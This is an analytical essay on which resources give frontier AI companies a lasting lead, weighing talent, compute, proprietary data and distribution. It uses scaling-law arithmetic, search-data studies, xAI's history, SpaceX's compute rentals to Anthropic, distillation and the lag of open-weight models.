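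The extra growth came mainly from new products, and the companies did not become more productive. It was also much stronger in companies that were already large. Babina and colleagues note that this fits theories in which large companies benefit more because they have more data. So some of the growth may be due to data rather than talent.

Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, looked at a more select group. They identified about 2,000 of the world's most influential AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States. Companies that hired more of them produced more from the same capital, staff and research spending. Doubling the number a company had hired went with a rise of 4.4% to 9.4% in value added, which here means sales minus the cost of goods sold. (Baviskar and colleagues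 give 6.2% to 13%, but those are the elasticities, which overstate the effect of a doubling.)

The two studies disagree about productivity, possibly because students of leading scientists bring tacit knowledge that most people with AI skills lack. But ambitious, well-run companies may be better at attracting these students. Baviskar and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, but they acknowledge that this comparison can't rule out effects from changes in management or strategy. Their data also leaves out private start-ups, where much frontier work takes place.

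### Who keeps the gain

None of this shows that companies keep the value talented people create. Value added includes researchers' salaries, so the elite graduates could be as productive as Baviskar and colleagues estimate and still receive the whole gain as pay.

In the $10 billion example, the researcher is worth up to $51 million a year to her employer. If its only serious rival spends $4 billion on training compute and has the same next-best candidate, the rival can gain $20 million by hiring her and will bid up to $21 million. Her employer can keep her for slightly more than that and gain nearly $30 million. But if the rival also spends $10 billion, bidding can push her pay up to $51 million, which leaves her employer no better off than if it had hired the other candidate. She is equally scarce and useful in both cases, but her employer earns a rent from her only when it has more compute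 than its rival.

There are few such people and few companies that can make full use of them. Allen told Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can keep funding pre-training. A researcher who leaves one of them has few other places to use her skills fully, which helps employers. But compensation packages in China suggest that a few rich companies competing for the same people are enough to drive up pay.

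Anthropic's accounts give a rough estimate of the split. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made roughly $1.4 billion. The $1.7 billion staff bill seems to cover the same quarter, since it implies about 5,300 workers. On these figures, employees received a little over half of what was left after all other costs. Kline and colleagues found a much lower share in patenting companies, where workers received 30% of the extra surplus. But the two measures differ, because much of Anthropic's staff bill is ordinary pay that employees could earn elsewhere, and many of them are not researchers.

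At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Kabir mentioned before the listing, the Anthropic staff's options and stock units would be worth about 15% of the company. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the cofounders hold about $200 billion, or 13%, in almost equal shares. Anthropic's talent has become very expensive, but even if the two holdings don't overlap, investors and other owners would have most of the company's value.

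Share prices are a better test than value added, because they reflect what investors expect to be left after the staff are paid. Rock used them to study what happened after Google unexpectedly gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in November 2015. The release let far more people learn to do work that had required rare expertise. Rock measured the AI skills at public companies from LinkedIn profiles and compared how their market values changed afterwards.

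Companies that already had AI staff gained the most. Among those with assets that made AI skills useful, each extra 1% of AI skills was associated with a gain of about $11 million in market value. Similar tests on other skills found no such jump. The companies had not become more productive in the short run. Rock attributes the gains to investors expecting AI talent to become cheaper, which made the companies' existing know-how, systems and projects more valuable.

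The companies in Rock's study gained when talent became less scarce, because they owned assets that complemented it. While a skill is rare, the people who have it can charge more for it. This weakens the case for treating scarce talent as the company's own advantage.

Frontier developers are trying to make research talent less scarce. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI would do more and more of the work of improving AI. If that succeeds, pay for most research skills could fall, and companies with plenty of compute would keep more of the gain. For a while, though, the few people with judgement the AI still lacked could become even more expensive.

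## The case that neither lasts without compute and distribution

Some people think that computing power (compute) matters more than data or talent. They accept that a company needs both, but point out that rivals can find substitutes for the data and hire away the researchers. Others who share these doubts think a lasting advantage comes from capital, distribution (ready access to customers), or an organisation that uses all its resources well.

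### Google's "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, wrote in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. The document leaked a month later. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named Sernau as the author.

Sernau thought talent gave Google little protection. Its researchers left for other companies so regularly, he argued, that Google should assume its rivals knew everything it knew. He saw little protection in data either, because outsiders were getting good results from small, carefully chosen datasets that anyone could download.

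His main evidence was how quickly outsiders had improved LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked in March 2023. Many of them used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each original table W alone and adds a correction, which it gets by multiplying two much thinner tables, B and A:

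W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 256 times fewer, if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Sernau wrote that people could now fine-tune a model on a laptop in an evening. One of his examples, Koala, cost $100 to train, and people preferred it or had no preference in more than half of comparisons with ChatGPT.

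He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good. He expected the value to go to whoever owned the platform that others built on, as Google does with Android and Chrome. He called Meta "the one clear winner" because so many people were improving its model for free.

His forecast has not held up well. The $100 paid only for the last step, after Meta had spent far more on pre-training. Some of the cheap models also learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. So although outsiders could cheaply imitate much of what the leaders had done, they couldn't necessarily build the next leading model cheaply. In late 2026 the best downloadable models still trailed the leaders by some months.

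Customers also proved willing to pay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions (quoted in a Verge article, copied on Techyes).

Sernau's worry about free models still persists. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that such models call into question the leading companies' spending on data centres. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic have remarkably talented staff and useful products but might never make a profit. In that case, talent would still create a great deal of value, but users would get most of it through low prices.

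### Compute and the money to pay for it

Compute helps a company do research as well as serve customers. Small-scale tests can mislead, and a company with more compute can test more ideas at closer to full scale. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

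Few companies can afford this. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes fundraising as the contest that will decide who gets the most computing power. The first of the two companies to list its shares would find it easier to pay for chips, data centres and talent. Mowshowitz reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion he estimates it has committed to spend on compute.

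*The Salience of Data*, a post on the investor's blog MBI Deep Dives, argues the opposite, that only data can give a developer a lasting lead, because all the leading developers will soon have access to similar compute and researchers move around too much. It quotes James Betker, an OpenAI engineer, who observed in 2023 that models trained on the same dataset for long enough end up much the same, whatever their design.

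But Betker was describing models that were large enough and trained for long enough, which takes a lot of compute. His observation may explain why one rich developer's model differs from another's. It has little bearing on companies that can't afford to train at that scale, for which compute is a barrier.

### Customers and distribution

A company that already has customers can release a new model to them immediately and get data from their use of it. Wingate, Burns and Barney used a similar argument when they predicted that the AI therapy start-up with the best relationships with clinics and patients would win.

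Anthropic has strong customer relationships by some measures. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. It also estimated that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier had since increased their total spending by at least 40%, even counting those who had left or cut back.

But these customers can leave easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June 2026 customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic is trying to move them to fixed multi-year contracts, but it has to offer lower prices in return. If customers stay only while the model is the best available, distribution doesn't protect the company from a better model.

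Distribution probably protects a company better when its AI is part of a product people already use for other reasons. Google can add a model to Search or Android without users having to choose it or even notice it.

### How six companies compare

If one resource mattered most, the companies with most of it should have the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. For the other companies, the table uses a rougher ranking from August. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* reported that many people put SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI, fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

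| Company | Exclusive data | Research staff | Compute | Distribution | Models' rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use of its coding tools | Seven co-founders still share control | Almost all rented | Mainly businesses | First (November) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations | Strong, but lost people to Meta | Mostly from partners | ChatGPT's huge audience | Second (November) |
| Google | YouTube, Search, Maps | Strong, but loses people to rivals | Own chips and data centres, plus some rented | Search, Android, Chrome | Top three (August) |
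| xAI | Posts on X | All 11 co-founders recruited by Musk reportedly gone | Owns a very large cluster | X | Fourth (August) |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | Expensive hires in 2025 | One of the largest budgets | Billions of users | Below fourth (August) |
| DeepSeek | None known | Small, sought-after team | Far less than the others | Free downloads and a chatbot | Below fourth (August) |

Meta is evidence that no single one of these resources is enough. It has private data, money, compute and a vast audience, and it paid heavily for researchers, but its models still rank below those of Anthropic, which started with no customers. MBI Deep Dives points out that Anthropic was worth only $15 billion in December 2023, when the big technology companies seemed to have almost unlimited capital, compute, talent and data.

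DeepSeek also did well with less compute. It reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 Nvidia chips, though that figure excludes the research that led up to the training run. DeepSeek's models trail the leaders, but by much less than one would expect from its compute alone.

One possible explanation is organisation, meaning how well a company sets priorities and keeps its researchers, engineers and product teams working together. Anthropic concentrated on coding early, for example, while larger companies spread their efforts. But nobody measures organisation independently, and if a company counts as well organised because it succeeded, the explanation can't be disproved. MBI Deep Dives similarly suggests that investors tend to credit a company's culture when they can't identify its real advantage.

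Six companies are also too few to tell these explanations apart. Even if each company is rated only strong or weak in data, staff, compute and distribution, there are 16 possible combinations, and six companies can cover at most six of them. Google is strong in all four, so its success fits every explanation.

It is also hard to tell causes from results. A good model attracts users, who supply data, and investors, whose money pays for staff and compute. According to MBI Deep Dives, Anthropic's coding products were not most widely used until December 2025. Much of the company's coding data is therefore probably a result of its success.

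The ranking is also limited because it compares models at one moment and leaves out profit. Positions change within months. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality in the third quarter of 2026, when the company's revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months. By November, Anthropic was first again. Google or Meta could also earn more from a slightly worse model than a start-up earns from the best one, because they have many more users.

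### What happened at xAI

xAI makes a better test, because it had exclusive data and enormous compute before it had a leading model. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and later merged it into xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, as Garfinkle and Oreskovic (2026) recount in *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion.

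X gave xAI a constant supply of new posts. For compute, xAI built Colossus, a group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2025 Musk's AI business, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion and spent $12.7 billion on capital investment, according to Tunguz. Its computing capacity grew from 0.4 gigawatts to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026, SiliconANGLE reports.

Meanwhile, its founding team was leaving. Musk had recruited 11 co-founders, and half of the founding team had left by 11 February 2026, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported in late March that the last two had gone. One of them, Manuel Kroiss, had led the pre-training team. Musk said that month that xAI was "not built right the first time around".

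PitchBook analyst Granda (2026) concluded in *SpaceX x Cursor* that X's data and xAI's compute had not been enough to produce models that could compete at the frontier. He thought the departures and the restructuring that followed had probably caused serious disruption. SpaceX has since bought the coding tool Cursor, partly for its data and engineers. Even so, Musk said in November that the upcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK.

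This is fairly strong evidence that exclusive data and compute do not guarantee a leading model. It is weaker evidence against proprietary data in general, because posts on X may not be very useful for training. Most are short, and few show whether a piece of work was done well, which is the information that makes coding records valuable.

xAI lost its most experienced people and its models stayed behind competitors' models, which gives some support to the case for talent. But the founders may have left because xAI was already behind, and the loss of the head of pre-training in March 2026 can't explain why earlier models trailed.

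Compute did help xAI, which became the fourth-placed developer, ahead of Meta, in only about three years. So compute may get a company close to the frontier quickly, but it isn't enough to catch the leaders.

### When a rival rents the compute

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting some of this compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to SpaceX's June prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is about $3,850 per chip per month. After the first three months, either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX kept enough capacity to train its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, according to its filing, as quoted in Willison (2026).

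The deal soon grew, and in October Anthropic disclosed that it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month.

SpaceX has made good money renting out compute. Its AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5 billion of SpaceX's revenue, equal to two-thirds of the AI division's total. The division also made its first profit.

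Some accounts make the business look even better than it is. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that the original rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month, based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips. Granda estimates that xAI spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025, more than ten months' rent at the original rate.

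The lease shows that a company can profit from owning scarce compute without having the best model, and that the developer of the best model need not own much compute. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

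In Barney's terms, compute is valuable, but companies with enough money can obtain it, so it keeps poorer companies out without giving one rich developer a lasting lead over another. SpaceX made a similar point when it told the US securities regulator that frontier compute was so scarce that other customers would easily take up Anthropic's capacity. A shortage also lets the owner charge high rents, which leaves its tenants with less of the gain.

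Renting compute also carries risks that owning it does not. Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute whether or not customers want its products. The companies it rents from include Google and SpaceX, which train competing models. From January 2027, SpaceX can give notice to end the first of its agreements with Anthropic, and then use the chips for Grok or rent them to someone else.

Anthropic might struggle to replace that capacity quickly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of the company's compute commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or come with a right to terminate. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company now plans to set up its own data centres. This would make it less dependent on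 its rivals.

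## Whether more data keeps a company ahead

Posts on X did not give xAI a leading model, though they may have been the wrong data. Even a company with the right data can lose its lead if a rival gets nearly the same results with much less data or finds a substitute for it. Researchers have measured the returns to extra data in model training, retail forecasting and web search, but the evidence on substitutes is newer and less precise.

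### What half the data costs a rival

Developers track pre-training by its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower is better. To find out how loss depends on data, a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fits this formula to the results:

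L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss (not labour, as in the earlier production function). N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much a small model and a shortage of data, respectively, add to the loss, and a and b set how quickly those additions shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

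The last term, B/D^b, is the part that comes from limited data. If a rival has a model of the same size but half the leader's data, its data term is 2^b times as large. The 2022 estimate of b was 0.28, which makes that term about 21% larger than the leader's.

That estimate was too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. They got 0.37, which raises the penalty for having half the data to 29%. One of the original team confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already found a value of 0.35 using a different collection of web text and assuming that a and b are equal.

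The 29% penalty applies only to the data term, which is a small part of the loss. The table uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues for a leader like Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions. The rival's model is the same size.

| Rival's data | Data term at b = 0.28 | Data term at b = 0.37 | Rival's total loss, corrected fit |
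|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 1× | 1× | 1.97 |
| Half | 1.21× | 1.29× | 2.00 (1% higher) |
| A tenth | 1.91× | 2.32× | 2.07 (5% higher) |
| A hundredth | 3.63× | 5.39× | 2.30 (17% higher) |

The leader would also see diminishing returns if it tried to pull further ahead. Doubling its data would lower its loss by 0.017. Doubling it again would take twice as much new text and lower the loss by only 0.013.

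A rival can also make up for missing data with a bigger model. On these constants, a rival with half the data could match the leader's loss by using a model about 2.4 times as large. Training it would take about 22% more computing power, and each answer would cost more too. But with less than about a seventh of the leader's data, no model would be large enough. So money can compensate for a moderate shortage of data but not a severe one, at least if the rival trains on each text only once. The rival can also reuse text, though. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* also found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having that much new text.

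These figures are only rough, because the formula is not very good at predicting much larger models from small ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grew as the gap in computing power between the two widened. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in another of DeepMind's three methods. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice, to increase model size and data in step, holds up under the corrections.

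Developers no longer follow that advice closely. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text costs less to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research on models that anyone can download, reports that recent ones used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 advice implies. Data can therefore be worth buying long after it stops improving quality much, because it lets a company serve the same quality more cheaply.

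### Why a lower loss is not a higher profit

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models whose losses differ by 1% might write equally good emails, while one fails far more often at reading an unusual scan or fixing an old banking program. The formula also treats every token alike, so a company can't use it to estimate the value of a hospital's private records. And it covers only pre-training, although the most valuable private data is usually added later.

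The profit from more data depends on whether customers notice the improvement and will pay for it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, every customer picks the better offer, so a small improvement can win the whole market. But if customers can't tell two products apart, a company earns nothing from having an enormous dataset. Research on forecasting and search provides better evidence, because researchers could measure something closer to what a business or its customers care about.

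### Amazon's forecasts

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) used Amazon's internal sales data to examine which kind of extra data made the company's forecasts of how much of each product it would sell more accurate. Patrick Bajari was Amazon's chief economist at the time.

Amazon can get more data by selling more products (N) or by selling the same product for longer (T). In theory, its forecast error should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, so Amazon must quadruple N or T to halve the corresponding term.

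Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew longer, with diminishing returns. Having more products made almost no difference. A small retailer that had sold the same kettle for as long as Amazon might therefore forecast its sales about as well, even without data on millions of other products. The advantage comes from a longer sales history, which a new rival can't buy but will eventually accumulate.

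Amazon's forecasts also improved over the years in ways that neither kind of data explained. Bajari and colleagues thought new models and better technology were responsible, which gives some of the credit to the people who built them.

The study measured accuracy inside one huge company, which may already have had all the products it needed to learn general patterns. A start-up might still gain a lot by going from ten products to a thousand.

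### Why search studies disagree

Search engines use people's clicks to improve their results, so they are a natural place to look for a data advantage. Economists have studied them using several research designs and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied what happened when search engines kept their logs for less time. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. If keeping less data had made the results worse, more people should have searched again or tried another search engine. Chiou and Tucker used UK web traffic data to compare each company with search engines that had not changed their policy at the time.

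They found no significant effect. After Bing's change, the share of its outgoing traffic that went to the average search site fell by 0.05 percentage points relative to the other engines, from a typical level of 0.85%. That drop is tiny, and a loss of quality should have raised the share. Yahoo's later increase to 18 months also had no detectable effect.

The result for Yahoo is less reassuring than it looks, since it is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 0.2 points, or a quarter of the typical level. The policies were also mainly meant to make old records anonymous. Bing deleted the internet addresses attached to old searches, for example, so it may have kept much of what helps it rank pages. Google, the market leader, changed nothing. (Tucker had previously received funding from Google for other research, as the paper discloses.)

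Schäfer and Sapi, in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, found that Yahoo's results for a search phrase improved as more users searched for it. In *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they found that Yahoo learned more from each additional user when it had more data on individual users. This links the two kinds of learning in Hagiu and Wright's theory. A company with more data on each user benefits more from having many users, so studies that look at only one kind of data may underestimate the advantage of size.

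*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) followed new queries on two large search engines. Results for queries that became moderately popular, with 1,000 to 2,000 clicks over a year, improved by about 2% to 3%, fastest while data was still scarce. He, Kannan and colleagues warned beforehand that scale might matter only in a range that any serious competitor could reach, and their result for moderately popular queries rather supports that. But scale also helped connect new queries to older ones with plenty of data, which benefits the bigger company even on phrases it has never seen.

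These studies were all observational, and popular phrases may differ from unpopular ones in ways unrelated to data. In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) instead ran an experiment with a small search engine called Cliqz. They kept its algorithm fixed, varied only the amount of user data it received, and had human assessors rate the results.

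For popular queries, Cliqz was about as good as Google. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the data. When Klein and colleagues gave the algorithm more data on rare queries, its results improved.

A hypothetical example helps reconcile the studies. Suppose the leader gets nine times as many searches as its rival, and each company's error on a query is 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has seen that query. For a query the rival has seen 10,000 times, the rival's error is 1% and the leader's is 0.3%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. For a query the rival has seen only four times, the errors are 50% and 17%, so the leader's extra data makes a noticeable difference only for the rare query.

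Deleting old logs may do little harm if recent ones already cover most popular searches. But small companies lack enough examples of unusual searches, and deleting old logs is a poor test of how much that matters. The experiment by Klein and colleagues comes closer to testing this and also separates the effect of data from that of algorithms, so it deserves more weight. However, it covered only one small company, Cliqz, and a better algorithm might have needed less data.

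Like search engines, AI assistants receive many unusual requests, but a language model can use related material to answer a question it hasn't seen before. This probably makes the number of users matter less than it does in search. The data that remains valuable covers cases where the general pattern fails.

### The order to share Google's search data

A US court has accepted that user data helped keep Google ahead. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. He found that Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this user data improved its results. Contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers brought in the users, so its data advantage came partly from distribution.

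In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search-index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results (syndication). The index data includes page addresses, when Google first and last visited each page, and spam scores, according to Particle.news' *Google Seeks Stay of Court-Ordered Search Data Sharing*. Advertising data is exempt. The order is meant to narrow what Hoodline (2026) calls the "scale gap".

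None of this had produced a result by early December 2026. A technical committee first has to settle how to protect users' privacy (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). Google appealed in January and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing. In May he refused for the time being, because the sharing was "still months away" and nobody could yet point to any harm from it (order quoted in MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

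The government has appealed too. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December. They are still disputing in the lower court what the original order requires.

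Google clearly thinks the data is worth defending. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, reports that the company warned of devastating effects on its ability to compete in AI, though a company in court has reason to exaggerate. Klein and colleagues think data sharing is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient, which seems right if users stay with the default search engine anyway. If the order takes effect, it should test the effect of sharing on a much larger scale than Cliqz could.

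### When an archive stops being an advantage

Martin Casado and Peter Lauten, investors at Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case against data moats, the idea that a company's data protects it from competitors, in their 2019 article *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*. They argued that start-ups often have only an advantage from scale, which weakens as they grow. Each new batch of data repeats more of what the company already has, so useful additions become harder to find and less valuable. Old data also becomes outdated.

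One example is a chatbot that answers customer-service questions. It soon learns the common ones, such as where a parcel is, from early transcripts. Most of the others are unusual, and customers ask many of them only once. In this case, more data stopped helping once the data covered about 40% of queries.

This is compatible with the finding by Klein and colleagues that data on rare queries was the most useful, because a query that is rare for Cliqz may still come up again, and then the earlier clicks help. Saving a question that nobody will repeat doesn't improve a simple chatbot. The chatbots of 2019 mostly matched each message to a list of known requests, whereas a modern language model can often understand an odd question without any examples. This further weakens the old chatbot company's position, because a rival can now rent a model that handles much of what the company's transcripts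 never covered.

BloombergGPT is a well-known test of how much a private archive helps. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in March 2023. It had trained the model on 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from its own archive, and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

BloombergGPT did not stay ahead of the general models for long. Later in 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Li and colleagues, compared published scores and reported new tests. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news, but BloombergGPT kept its lead in picking out the names of companies and people.

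GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much computing power to train as Bloomberg's model, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of the archive's value. The archive might have improved GPT-4 as well. But Bloomberg's rivals didn't need it to overtake Bloomberg's model, which is what matters for a lasting advantage. Bloomberg can still earn money from its documents by letting a general model look things up in them. The documents are then valuable as information that customers want, rather than as training material.

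Supporters of data moats reply that an archive is the wrong example, because a product in daily use keeps supplying its owner with fresh data, while a copy goes out of date. If data loses half its value every year and a company collects 10 units a year, its stock settles at 20 units. Someone who steals a copy at that point and collects nothing new has 10 units left after one year and 2.5 after three.

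By the same arithmetic, though, a newcomer that wins as many users as the leader has 10 units after one year and 15 after two, against the leader's 20. When data ages quickly, years of history add little, and the lead depends on still having more users than anyone else. The reply is therefore valid, but it means the data advantage lasts only as long as the company keeps its customers.

Usage data may have become more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that this reliance makes access to real-world use a key factor in further progress. He also thinks closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar test scores. This could be because their developers learn things from customers that benchmarks miss, or because their engineering is better.

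### What can replace missing data

Developers can have a model write its own training material, such as rephrased textbooks, invented practice problems or conversations in a language with few examples online. This synthetic data is cheap, and it works well for turning knowledge the model already has into a more useful form.

Synthetic data can't supply facts that nobody gave the model generating it. A model without access to a bank's fraud records can generate plausible frauds, but it can't identify which ones that bank's customers actually commit. Repeated training on a model's own output can also make rare cases disappear, because the model produces too few of them and each new version trains on even fewer. Synthetic data is therefore weakest on unusual cases, which is also where real data helped most in the search experiment.

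Automatic checking avoids part of this problem. A model might solve a hard programming task in only 5 of 100 attempts, but software tests can pick out those five. Training then makes similar solutions more likely, and no person has to write an answer. The same method works for mathematics problems with a known result. The developer still needs good tasks and reliable tests, which is one reason companies pay experts to write them. But the developer can reuse each task many times.

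Coding is one of the best sources of usage data, but it is also the field where a rival can most easily do without that data, because automated tests can check the code. Users' corrections still contain something the tests don't, namely what the developer wanted. In law or medicine, no program can check the advice, so a substitute for usage data is much harder to find.

All those attempts take computing power, which is also scarce, so replacing data with automatic checking favors rich developers.

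### Learning from a rival's model

A poorer company can avoid some of that cost through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. The better model's answers contain part of what it learned from its owner's private data, so anyone who can buy the answers can learn from them too. Selling access to the model can therefore make the private data less valuable, even if the owner never shares the data itself.

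Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation can make up the difference for a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It concludes, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can probably make the company's computing power go several times further, but not ten times. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what Olmo 3 used in pre-training, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025.

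How well it works depends on the skill and on the size of the student. These are the scores of R1 and of three smaller models that learned from its answers:

| Model | Active parameters | School competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
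| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small student model kept most of R1's mathematics score but less than half of its science score. An application company that needs one narrow skill can therefore copy much of that skill cheaply. A frontier developer that wants a broad model gains less from copying and still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Developers object to distillation because they pay for the original research while the imitator gets part of the benefit. They can forbid it in their terms of service, look for customers who buy suspiciously large numbers of answers, or keep their best models to themselves. But strict checks put off honest customers, and a model kept private brings in no revenue from sales.

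Competitors can copy methods as well as answers. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, sometimes with much less computing power. However, Epoch AI notes that the leaders copy too, and that a training run may take three months even for a company that knows exactly what to do, by which time the leader has made further progress.

### How long a model stays ahead

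The time open-weight models take to catch up gives a rough idea of how quickly a lead erodes. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.) In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a closed model reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released in November.

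Other measures put open models somewhat further behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, counting an open model as caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. The average would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

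These figures probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to do well on the public ones. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released.

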